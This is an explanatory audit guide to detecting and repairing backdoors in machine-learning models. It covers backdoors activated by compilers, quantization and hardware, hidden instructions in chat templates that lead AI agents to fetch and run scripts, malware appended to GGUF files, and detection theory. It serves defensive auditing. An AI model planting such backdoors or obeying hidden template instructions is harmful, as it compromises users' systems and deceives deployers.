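Comparing the stored arrays shows which weights changed and by how much, but the size of a change is a poor guide to its effect. Suppose the last layer calculates a score as 2a + b, and b is zero on every clean input. Changing the 2 to 2.1 raises every clean score by 5%. Changing the weight on b from 1 to 9 leaves clean scores unchanged, but adds 8 to the score whenever b is 1.

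An exact match with trusted weights rules out tampering with the weights. If only some arrays differ, the auditor can restore the trusted values one layer at a time and see when a suspicious behavior stops. This works only if the auditor already has an input that produces the behavior.

The contestants in Jane Street's backdoor puzzle had no such input. zxsimon says they did have the complete weights and a service that returned internal values, and that the organizers apparently spent 20,000 GPU-hours on the three main models. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* describes cracking some of the models with white-box methods, which use a model's internals, after an approach based on prompts and activations failed. DeepSeek publishes the original weights of DeepSeek-V3, so a contestant could also subtract them from the altered weights to see where training had changed them.

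### Adapters

A LoRA adapter stores a change to a weight matrix W as two thin matrices, B and A. The adapted model uses

W′ = W + BA

If W is 4,096 × 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, B is 4,096 × 16 and A is 16 × 4,096, so the adapter holds only 131,072.

When the adapter comes as a separate file, the auditor can use the same model with the adapter switched off as an ideal reference. The adapter is meant to change the outputs, so the auditor has to judge whether each difference fits its stated purpose. For example, a changed web address in a tool call doesn't fit the purpose of an adapter for summarizing contracts.

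Publishers often merge the adapter into the base weights W and release only the merged weights W′. The auditor can then subtract W from W′ and check the rank of the difference. Rank is the number of linearly independent rows, so a matrix with rows (2, 4) and (1, 2) has rank 1, because the second row is half the first. If a publisher declares an adapter of rank 16 but the difference has rank 24, the adapter doesn't account for the whole change. Rounding adds small components that can raise the measured rank, so the auditor should count only components well above the rounding error. A low rank doesn't show that the adapter is safe, since a backdoor can fit inside it.

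CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026) presents a two-stage method for detecting backdoored LoRA models before deployment. CrowdStrike sells security software, so an auditor should first test the method on adapters whose history they know and count the misses and false alarms.

### Information hidden in weights

An attacker can alter a model's weights without changing its answers. In *(A)iSpy*, Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) describe a malicious extension for ONNX Runtime that monitors a training run and hides the run's settings, such as the learning rate and batch size, in the finished weights. Anyone with the right secret can read them from the published model. The researchers recovered the settings with no bit errors in all 19 combinations of model and dataset, and they report that the hidden message resists fine-tuning and pruning.

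This leak harms the publisher by exposing its training recipe, but it doesn't harm the model's users. A tensor comparison can't reveal it because the extension acts before anyone has saved a clean copy. The publisher could repeat the training in a fresh installation with the same data and random seed, then compare the weights. This works only if the hardware and software give repeatable results, and for a large model it would take as much computation as the original run.

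The extension can also strengthen a backdoor during training. With it, a single poisoned example produced an attack success rate above 97% on three image datasets. Five malware scanners flagged none of the extension's files, and BAIT didn't flag the trained models. Rahaman and colleagues also report that Netron flagged nothing in the exported graphs, but this means little because Netron is only a viewer.

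Another version uses a runtime extension to change a clean model's scores as it runs, so the audit has to include the runtime. The auditor should list every extension in the production system and compare the system's outputs with those from a fresh official installation. Some accelerators rely on the same kind of extension, so the auditor may have to keep one and verify its origin.

### Lower precision

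Quantization rounds many different weights to the same value, so two full-precision models can behave differently and still produce the same quantized file. A model can therefore pass its tests at full precision and misbehave after quantization, even if nobody tampers with the conversion. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) cites four papers from 2021 to 2024 whose models became backdoored only after quantization.

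Repeating the conversion doesn't expose this backdoor, because the quantizer worked correctly. The auditor has to test the converted model. If a product ships in 4-bit and 8-bit versions, both need testing, because their weights are rounded to different values.

In a differential test between the full-precision and quantized models, the auditor can check whether the changed answers shift in the same direction. Ordinary rounding mostly changes answers that were already close, and the new answers should vary. If 200 of 10,000 answers change and 190 of those move to the same class, or begin to recommend the same product, ordinary rounding is an unlikely explanation. The auditor can then add a little random noise to the full-precision weights and quantize again. A behavior that depends on precise rounding should weaken or disappear.

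Gradient-based trigger searches don't work directly on integer weights. The auditor can multiply the stored numbers by their scales to recover the values the quantized model uses, load those into the full-precision graph, and search there. Before the search, the reconstructed model should pass a differential test against the quantized file, because some formats also round intermediate values.

### Malicious compilers

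In a 1984 lecture, the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a compiler that inserts a backdoor into the programs it compiles, so reviewing their source code doesn't reveal it. ImpNet, a research attack by Clifford and colleagues, applies the idea to neural networks. As Childress and colleagues describe it, ImpNet inserts a trigger detector into the compiler's internal version of the graph (its intermediate representation), so the exported file does not contain the backdoor.

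An auditor who controls the compilation can save the intermediate representation after each stage and compare it with the ONNX graph, using the same matching methods as before. ONNX Runtime, which optimizes a graph when loading it, can save the optimized version for this comparison. Childress and colleagues say that nobody can find the trigger without reverse-engineering the compiled machine code, but that applies to someone who receives only the finished program.

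A malicious compiler could, however, leave its additions out of the saved listings or make them after the last listing is saved. For a stronger check, the auditor can build the compiler from reviewed source on a separate machine, compile the same model with this build and the original compiler, and compare the machine code. If the builds aren't reproducible, the auditor has to disassemble the program and account for every comparison and jump that depends on the input.

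### Honest compilers

Chen and colleagues show that an official, unmodified compiler can also activate a backdoor. Fusing operators changes the order of the arithmetic, as in one of the paper's examples:

((0.1x + 0.3) − 0.1) / √1.0 → 0.1x + 0.2

The two sides are equal on paper. On a computer using 64-bit numbers, 0.3 − 0.1 gives 0.19999999999999998, so the results can differ slightly.

Chen and colleagues first measured these differences in ordinary models. They compiled three image classifiers with PyTorch's compiler, TVM and ONNX Runtime, for a CPU and a GPU, and ran 100 test images through each version. The scores differed by less than a millionth and no label changed. However, a sample of 100 images with no changed labels is still consistent with labels changing on up to about 3% of images, and the test images contained no triggers.

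They then trained six classifiers so that these tiny differences would matter only when a trigger was present:

| Measure | Before compilation | After compilation |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's answer on triggered images | 0.6% to 10.8% | 96.6% to 100% |
| Clean images with the same label as before | Not applicable | 99.91% to 100% |

The rates before compilation are about what guessing would give. The paper's abstract rounds both results after compilation to 100%. Two text models, BERT and RoBERTa, gave similar results, with a success rate of 99% after compilation.

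The compiler's intermediate representation contains only legitimate optimizations, so inspecting it wouldn't expose this backdoor. The auditor has to run the compiled program. Neural Cleanse and three other detectors gave the uncompiled models scores close to those of clean ones, but those models had no working backdoor to detect. Neural Cleanse needs gradients, which compiled programs usually can't calculate. A search like DeBackdoor's needs only the model's outputs, so it could run on the compiled program. The auditor could also have it look for inputs whose outputs differ widely between the compiled and uncompiled models. Chen and colleagues didn't test such a search.

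Whether a backdoor activates can depend on the compiler's settings as much as on which compiler is used. One model gave the attacker's answer on 99.79% of triggered images when PyTorch's compiler built it for a GPU, but on only about 10.8% under the other five combinations of compiler and processor. An auditor who compiled it for a CPU would see nothing unusual. Further training weakened the backdoors without removing them. In three models, the success rate fell from about 100% to 24.43%, 18.39% and 4.78%, compared with clean baselines of 9.95%, 9.95% and 1.10%.

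The paper also reports "natural triggers" in 31 of the 100 most-downloaded image models it examined on Hugging Face, none of which the researchers had altered. The method looks for a picture on which the top two scores are so close that compilation can change which is higher, then measures how many pixels it can randomize while the label still flips at least 80% of the time. In one example it randomized 25,373 pixels. If the picture was 224 × 224, a common size, the other half still had to stay fixed. These triggers are closer to the borderline predictions that quantization changes than to a backdoor in which a small patch produces a chosen answer, so the result doesn't mean that a third of popular models are backdoored.

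### The same weights on different hardware

In November 2026, CertiK, a security company that sells audits, demonstrated a language model whose behavior depended on the machine it ran on. *Weight2Shell* (2026) describes an altered version of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. The model was connected to OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which had permission to run commands. When the model ran on a MacBook, a greeting caused Codex to open the Calculator. When it ran on a remote NVIDIA A100, the model answered the same greeting politely. The weight files on the two machines had matching SHA-256 hashes, and the model didn't check the device's name.

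The cause was a difference in how the machines handle extremely small numbers. The model stores its weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format whose smallest normal positive number is 2⁻¹²⁶. Below that, it can represent less precise values called subnormals, down to 2⁻¹³³. CertiK doubled 4,096 numbers, each equal to 2⁻¹³⁰ or −2⁻¹³⁰:

| Machine | Correct products | Products equal to zero |
|---|---|---|
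| NVIDIA A100, with PyTorch's CUDA code | 4,096 | 0 |
| Apple M5 Max, with PyTorch's MPS code | 0 | 4,096 |

The format can represent the correct answers, 2⁻¹²⁹ and −2⁻¹²⁹, exactly. The test therefore isolates a repeatable difference between the two systems, but it doesn't measure how reliably the backdoor works. The Hacker News' *New Weight2Shell Attack Hides AI Backdoors That Activate on Specific Hardware* (2026) explains that training made the model's behavior depend on a value that stays nonzero on the A100 but becomes zero on the Mac. The same approach could make a model answer requests on one machine that it would refuse on another.

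An auditor should test the model on the hardware, runtime version and number format that the product will use. An auditor without a Mac can imitate this difference by replacing every subnormal with zero during a run. If the output changes noticeably, the model depends on numbers around 10⁻³⁹, which is hard to explain in an ordinary model. The auditor can also log where subnormals appear and whether later layers enlarge them.

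That test wouldn't find a backdoor that relies on additions being done in a different order. *FloatDoor* (Loose, Sander and colleagues, 2026) uses such differences to build a backdoor that the platform triggers, so the input needs no trigger. Ordinary tests may reveal this kind of backdoor, but only if they run on the platform that triggers it.

Testing on every platform may become easier. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* describes software that reproduces the exact outputs of several NVIDIA GPUs without that hardware, if the auditor knows the deployment's settings. Auditors could use it to check whether a production server ran the approved model and configuration. An exact match wouldn't show that the model is free of backdoors, because a faithful emulation reproduces a backdoor too.

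CertiK's backdoor, Chen and colleagues' backdoor, and backdoors that appear after quantization all require specially trained weights. If the weights match a trusted publisher's exactly, nobody has added such a backdoor since publication. The extra tests matter most when the auditor has no trusted weights, or has them only for an earlier version.

### Chat templates

A chat template is a small program, usually written in Jinja2, that turns a conversation into the single sequence of tokens a language model reads. A GGUF file stores the template in its metadata, beside the weights, and the template runs before every reply. Someone can edit it to add hidden instructions when the user's message contains a certain phrase, without changing the weights or the architecture.

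Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, tested backdoors in chat templates on 18 models and four programs for running them. Factual accuracy fell from 90% to 15% on average when the trigger was present, and they measured no loss when it was absent. Hugging Face's automatic scans flagged none of the altered files.

Some scanners look for templates that could run arbitrary code on the user's computer if the software doesn't isolate them. Palo Alto Networks' *PAIT GGUF 101* covers this danger, and JFrog has a similar rule. A template that only adds text to the conversation can pass both checks.

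The auditor should extract the template from the file itself, because the model's web page may show a different one. In *Trust at Inference Time*, Hodgkinson recommends comparing the two. It is better to compare the embedded template with the original developer's, since whoever uploaded the file may control both the embedded template and the one on the web page. Hodgkinson found many differences with innocent causes, such as support for another program.

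A template is short enough to read in full. Fogel and colleagues added fewer than ten lines to templates that can run to hundreds, so the auditor should list every condition and identify what it checks. Most check the speaker's role or the available tools. A condition that searches the user's words needs an explanation, although some legitimate templates search messages for markers around a model's reasoning. The auditor can also run both templates on the same conversations and compare their output character by character. Rounding can't cause differences in this text, so any unexplained difference is significant.

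Two surveys give different counts of the templates to check. Hodgkinson, writing for the data-analysis company Splunk, examined about 156,000 models listed in January 2026. He reduced them to roughly 50 templates worth inspecting and found nothing malicious. Fogel and colleagues counted 3,130 distinct templates across about 180,000 repositories in April 2026. Three months of growth can't explain the gap, so the surveys must have grouped or selected templates differently. An analyst who merges similar templates can miss a rare malicious one.

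### Data after the last tensor

*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on November 26, 2026. It reports five malicious models, which had 2,428 downloads by the next day. Hugging Face counts downloads, not people, so there may be fewer victims than the title says, and a download doesn't mean the malicious code ran.

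Two of the models had a Windows remote-control program attached to the end of the file. Software that runs GGUF models reads only the parts listed in the header, so the program had no effect on loading or on the model's answers. An altered chat template made the model begin its replies with a command, and the program started only if the user ran that command. The other three models had no attached program, but had templates that contained instructions for AI agents to download and run a script when a trigger phrase appeared.

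To find attached data, the auditor calculates where the file should end. If the weights start at byte 4,096 and the farthest array ends 1,500,000 bytes after that, the file should be 1,504,096 bytes long, plus a few bytes of padding. If it is 13,504,096 bytes long, the auditor has to explain the other 12 million bytes. This check works even if the auditor can't recognize the hidden data. According to Düzgün, antivirus programs and scanners that read only the last few kilobytes can miss it. The safetensors loader rejects files with extra bytes, but models in that format can still come with a malicious template in a separate file.

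Each update to a model needs its own audit, even if only the metadata changes. According to HeadTopics' *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告*, the two files with attached programs appeared on November 14 and 16, and their templates changed on November 26. For the first 10 to 12 days, an auditor who read only the template would have found nothing wrong, while the length check would have caught both files.

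Other reports don't independently confirm the figures. *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026), from a Russian technology site, credits them to Düzgün, who also promotes his own free scanner. *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, by the Hong Kong reporter 黃, also cites Düzgün's site, but adds that Hugging Face had removed all five models by November 29, after 2,807 downloads. The removal suggests Hugging Face accepted the finding. Five models in 3.27 million is a minimum, since the scan could find only the kinds of tampering it looked for.

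### What theory says about undetectable backdoors

Better scanners can't solve every case. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves two main results about what an auditor can detect in a reasonable computing time.

The first method works on any classifier, assuming secure digital signatures exist. An attacker can alter the model so that someone who can only run the original and altered versions can't feasibly find an input on which they differ. A differential test would therefore miss the backdoor even with a perfect reference. But the altered model has to contain a signature check, which an auditor could find by comparing the graphs.

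In the second, the auditor can see all the weights and the training data and still can't tell a backdoored model from a clean one. The proof covers random Fourier features, a method that draws the first layer's weights at random and trains only what comes after. The attacker tampers only with the random draw, and the proof assumes that the Continuous Learning With Errors problem is hard. A similar proof covers networks with one hidden layer of random ReLUs and assumes that sparse principal component analysis is hard. Neither proof covers a ResNet or a language model, where training changes every layer. Childress and colleagues leave out these limits when they say the result shows that edited weights can be indistinguishable from clean ones.

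The second result applies when an auditor has only the suspect model to examine. An auditor who also has the exact weights from an honest training run can detect any later change by comparing the files. If the publisher of the reference weights planted the backdoor, the files match and the theorem applies again. Retraining with new random numbers gives the auditor a replacement for the suspect model but not a useful comparison, since the weights would differ even without a backdoor.

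Removing a backdoor can be easier than detecting it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, prove that this is possible when the correct answers follow a simple enough rule. Suppose the rule is linear with no constant term, so that the right answer for x + r is the answer for x plus the answer for r. Instead of asking the model f about x directly, the user picks a random r and calculates

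f(x + r) − f(r)

If the correct answer is 3x but the backdoored model returns 100 for x = 5, we can avoid querying it at 5. Picking a random r, such as 2, gives f(7) − f(2) = 21 − 6 = 15, which is correct. The attacker controls the output at x = 5 but can't predict which two inputs the model will receive. If the model is wrong on 1% of random inputs, both answers are right at least 98% of the time, and repeating the calculation with other values of r makes an error less likely.

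The paper extends this to rules close to linear or polynomial functions. It also gives a method that takes more computation but cleans the whole model when a few simple wave patterns account for much of the correct rule. Both methods only require running the model, but they depend on the task having a particular structure, and nobody has shown that recognizing people in photographs or answering questions in English has it.

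## Judging a finding, repairing the model and reporting

An auditor may find odd branches and get scanner alerts without proving that someone planted a backdoor. The right response depends on how much the auditor has shown and how easily the product could use a different model.

### From a difference to a working trigger

The altered camera model shows how the evidence can build up:

| Evidence | In the camera model | Decision it supports |
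|---|---|---|
| An unexplained structural difference | Three extra operators read the image | Delay deployment, ask the publisher and inspect the branch |
| A dormant branch | The selection condition is false for every clean picture | Keep the file out of production unless someone can show an innocent purpose |
| A dormant branch that changes the output when forced | Setting the condition to true gives "no person" | Reject or repair the file, and warn the publisher privately |
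| A real input that activates the branch | A picture with the trigger gives "no person" | Withdraw deployed copies, search saved inputs for the trigger, and alert the hub and other users |

If another model would do the job, the auditor can reject the file after the first finding, because rejecting a file, unlike accusing its publisher, doesn't require proof. A branch that changes the output when the auditor forces it to run is still suspect even if a search finds no trigger, since the condition may be too complicated for any search to satisfy.

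### What a scanner alert means

Protect AI, a security company whose findings database Palo Alto Networks now hosts, uses the code PAIT-ONNX-200 for ONNX models with suspected architectural backdoors. Palo Alto Networks' *Understanding Model Threats* describes such a backdoor as typically a parallel path from input to output, and says that a flagged model contains one. The same company's *Understanding Model Security Rules* defines backdoor threats as models "specifically designed" to support hidden paths, which implies intent. But a parallel path is only a structural feature, and many ordinary models have one.

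The database entries are more cautious. Palo Alto Networks' entry *nvidia / GEAR-SONIC*, for an NVIDIA model scanned on July 27, 2026, has the description "ONNX Model Contains Architectural Backdoor" but lists the result as "Suspicious". It doesn't identify an operator or a trigger. According to Palo Alto Networks' *Reporting New Threats*, the database classifies models as safe, unsafe or suspicious, and users can dispute a finding.

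JFrog, a competing vendor, uses the label ONNX-BACKDOOR. The title of JFrog's *ONNX model with architectural backdoor causing unexpected outputs* asserts that there is a backdoor, but the text says only that a model "may be backdoored" and describes no test that would confirm it or rule it out. An auditor should treat a finding with either label as an unexplained structural difference until the vendor supplies more evidence.

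The total number of alerts is a poor measure of architectural backdoors. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025) reports 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. That total covers every kind of issue, including files that could run code when loaded, and the post doesn't count architectural backdoors separately. Childress and colleagues present the whole total in their introduction as alerts for backdoor-like structures, and later mention 57 suspect ONNX graphs.

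Even an accurate scanner can produce mostly false alarms if backdoors are rare. Suppose one model in 10,000 has a backdoor, and a scanner flags 90% of those and 1% of clean models. In a million models, it would flag 90 backdoored models and 9,999 clean ones, so fewer than one alert in 100 would be correct. If further inspection cleared 99% of the false alarms and kept every real backdoor, about 100 clean models would remain flagged along with the 90 backdoored ones, and nearly half of the alerts would be correct.

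Nobody has published error rates for ONNX graph alerts. JFrog found that more than 96% of the Hugging Face models that pickle scanning marked "unsafe" were false positives, but that figure concerns code hidden in pickle files, and JFrog was promoting its own scanner. JFrog also found dangerous models that other scanners had marked safe, so a file that raises no alert may still be dangerous.

### The SoccerTwos case

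The best-known PAIT-ONNX-200 alert is for SoccerTwos, a small model that plays simulated soccer. Hugging Face's *MLAgents-SoccerTwos* shows the flagged file in the official account of Unity Technologies, which makes the game engine and training toolkit.

Childress and colleagues contradict themselves about such cases. In the background section of their survey, they cite SoccerTwos and say that no public analysis has triggered the flagged branches. In their taxonomy, however, they call Protect AI's findings the "first confirmed examples" of backdoors inserted during export, and describe branches activated by specific triggers. Both passages refer to the same alert codes. The first claim fits the public evidence better, because the database entries don't identify any triggers. The survey also quotes Protect AI as having "identified additional architectural backdoors", but in the original post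 those words introduce a paragraph about scanning more file formats.

Other records suggest a harmless cause. Hugging Face's *poca-SoccerTwos* shows the same warning on ONNX files of models that an unrelated user trained for the same game. Palo Alto Networks' *dyingc / ppo-SnowballTarget* and *crowbarmassage / ppo-Pyramids* show it for models that two more users trained for other games. These users probably did not all plant backdoors. The toolkit's exporter probably writes a structure that triggers the warning, although a tampered exporter would produce the same pattern. An auditor could check by exporting a model with a reviewed copy of the toolkit and tracing any parallel path.

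A suspicious branch may be an action mask, an extra input that marks forbidden moves in many game-playing models. The graph uses the mask to suppress the scores of those moves, and the mask reaches the output without passing through a learned layer. If every move is allowed during testing, the mask has no effect, so its branch looks dormant. Forcing the mask changes the output, and so does a real game position with a forbidden move. An action mask would therefore meet every test in the evidence table while working as its designers intended. Even with a working trigger, the auditor has to decide whether the behavior fits the model's documented purpose.

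In *security warning on model.onnx*, hugging-joe asked Minish Lab, which publishes text models, about a similar alert. The lab replied that it believed the alert was a false positive caused by the model's unusual design, and linked to its export script. The script is useful because an auditor can review it, run it and compare the graphs, though the lab's reply is not independent evidence.

### Why retraining is not enough

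Teams often fine-tune a downloaded model on their own data, which can weaken a backdoor in the weights. It has no such effect on a well-built graph backdoor. In the blank-output design by Langford and colleagues, the altered model computes

g(x) = (1 − d(x)) f(x)

where f is the original model and d is a trigger detector with no trainable weights. Training adjusts each weight w according to how much a small change in it would affect the output:

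∂g/∂w = (1 − d(x)) ∂f/∂w

The model trains normally on clean inputs, where d(x) = 0, but on triggered inputs d(x) = 1 and the right-hand side is zero, so training changes nothing. This is also true if the team knows the trigger and adds triggered examples with the correct labels, a method called adversarial unlearning.

Less careful designs can disappear during training. Bober-Irizar and colleagues found that if a detector sometimes responds to ordinary training images, the model can learn to cancel its effect. Their main backdoor rarely did so, and they tested it in three settings against BadNets and "Handcrafted", which edits the weights directly:

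| Setting | BadNets | Handcrafted | Architectural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model used as supplied | 10.1% accuracy on triggered images | 19.6% | 10.0% |
| Model fine-tuned on new data | Faded gradually | Gone after one pass through the data | Remained |
| All weights reset and retrained | Gone | Gone | Remained |

In the first setting, 10% is the same as guessing. (Langford and colleagues reprint these results as tests of AlexNet, but Bober-Irizar and colleagues say they used VGG-11, another image classifier.) In the second, a user took a model trained on German traffic signs and fine-tuned it on a smaller set of Belgian ones. In the third, the user kept only the architecture and trained it to recognize celebrities. The trigger still reduced accuracy to chance, while the models that had once contained the other two backdoors responded like a model that never had one.

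Ring and Divyanshu saw the same difference when they fine-tuned the two backdoored camera models on clean data:

| Backdoor | Clean accuracy before and after | Attacker's answer on triggered images before and after |
|---|---|---|
| In the graph | 76.77% → 77.43% | 100% → 100% |
| Learned in training | 67.39% → 77.32% | 73.82% → 35.68% |

The learned backdoor's success rate fell to near the unaltered model's baseline of 36.16%. Ring and Divyanshu expected longer training to reduce it further, but any such drop would reflect better recognition of people rather than a weaker backdoor. Clean accuracy rose in both models, so a team that judged the repair by accuracy alone would have approved the model whose backdoor still worked every time.

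### Removing the branch

To repair the camera model, an engineer can connect the output directly to the second fully connected layer, then delete the selection operator and the three branches that lead to it. The repaired graph should have the same 13 operators as the original and give the same scores as the altered model on clean pictures.

If an imperfect detector was already in the graph during training, the weights may have adapted to its faint signal. Removing the detector can then shift the scores, and the model may need some fine-tuning to recover.

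There is little evidence about how well removal works in practice. Childress and colleagues report that cutting out a branch reduced attack success from 100% to 2%, but they credit the result to Bober-Irizar and colleagues, whose paper describes no such experiment. They also say that a remaining success rate of around 40% means other hidden branches exist. That conclusion would be wrong for the camera model, whose rate was 36.16% without any backdoor. With 100 test pictures, chance often moves the measured rate by about five points, so 40% would be unremarkable. With 10,000 pictures, chance usually moves it by about half a point, so 40% would need an explanation.

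The retest should include the known trigger, with the unaltered model as a baseline if there is one. The auditor should also repeat the branch inspection on the whole repaired graph, because an attacker may have added a second branch with a different trigger. If the team later exports or compiles the model again, a compromised tool could put the branch back, so each new build needs another comparison.

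### Rebuilding from source

A rebuild replaces the suspect file with a fresh export from reviewed code and trusted weights. It is usually the better repair because it doesn't depend on finding every hidden branch in the old file. If trusted weights aren't available, the team can load the suspect file's weights into the clean architecture, which removes a graph backdoor but keeps any backdoor in the weights. Retraining from scratch removes both, provided the training data and code are clean.

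The auditor should compare the new file's graph with that of a separately made export, check the file's weights and run the product's usual accuracy tests. The auditor should also test the file with any known trigger. If the trigger still works, the backdoor probably came from something the old and new builds share, such as the architecture code, the weights or the exporter.

### Adding learned layers around the model

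When a team can't replace or edit a model, it can add trainable layers before the input and after the output, which Langford and colleagues call a weight sandbox. The first layers slightly change each input, which may distort the trigger before it reaches the backdoor's detector. The researchers say in one passage that sandboxes effectively disrupted their backdoors while preserving accuracy, but in another that performance fell slightly and the backdoors were only partly disabled. They give no success rates that would resolve the difference, so an auditor should plan for the weaker result.

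A sandbox can also move a trigger without removing it. Suppose the detector responds only when a pixel equals 0.6, and the new layer changes each pixel value x to 0.8x + 0.1. The old trigger becomes 0.58 and no longer works, but a pixel value of 0.625 becomes 0.6 and activates the detector. If the auditor tests only the old trigger, the repair will look complete. The auditor has to search the combined model for triggers again and measure its clean accuracy.

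This repair doesn't transfer easily to language models either. Their inputs are token numbers, and a detector can read those numbers before any learned layer changes them. A sandbox is best used as a temporary measure while the team finds or builds a replacement:

| Repair | What may remain | Main retest |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the branch | Other branches, or a backdoor in the weights | Compare the graph and repeat the branch inspection |
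| Rebuild from source | A backdoor in the source, weights or tools | Compare with a separate export and check the weights |
| Add learned layers | The entire backdoor, perhaps with a different trigger | Repeat the trigger search on the combined model |

### What the audit report must state

A verdict of "passed" is of little use without the details that let someone else repeat the work. The report should give:

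- the hash of every file, including separate weight files, templates and configuration files, and whether the hashes match the deployed copies;
- the reference, where it came from, and any source code, weights or tools it shares with the candidate;
- the name, version and settings of each exporter, optimizer, comparison program, scanner and runtime, as well as the hardware;
- the input shapes, batch sizes and number formats that the auditor tested, beside those that the product allows;
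- every unexplained difference, with the names of the operators in the delivered file and the strongest evidence obtained for each;
- the tests, with the number and source of the inputs, the tolerances and any failures;
- the layers, nested graphs, custom operators and cache outputs that the auditor didn't examine, and the reason.

A scanner that crashes or can't read a file has given no verdict, and the report shouldn't list that file as clean. *Beyond F1* (2026), a benchmark of three open-source model scanners, measures separately how often a scanner reaches a verdict and how often its verdicts are correct. If a scanner reads 60 of 100 files and judges 57 of them correctly, its accuracy on the files it read is 95%, but it has given a correct verdict on only 57% of the collection.

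The wording of a finding should match the evidence. If the auditor of the camera model had forced the condition but hadn't found the trigger, the report could read: "An extra branch connects the image to the output. It had no effect on 10,000 clean pictures. Forcing its condition to true changed the answer to 'no person'. We found no picture that activates it." The publisher can check each sentence, and a customer can decide whether to use the model without first deciding whether someone meant harm.
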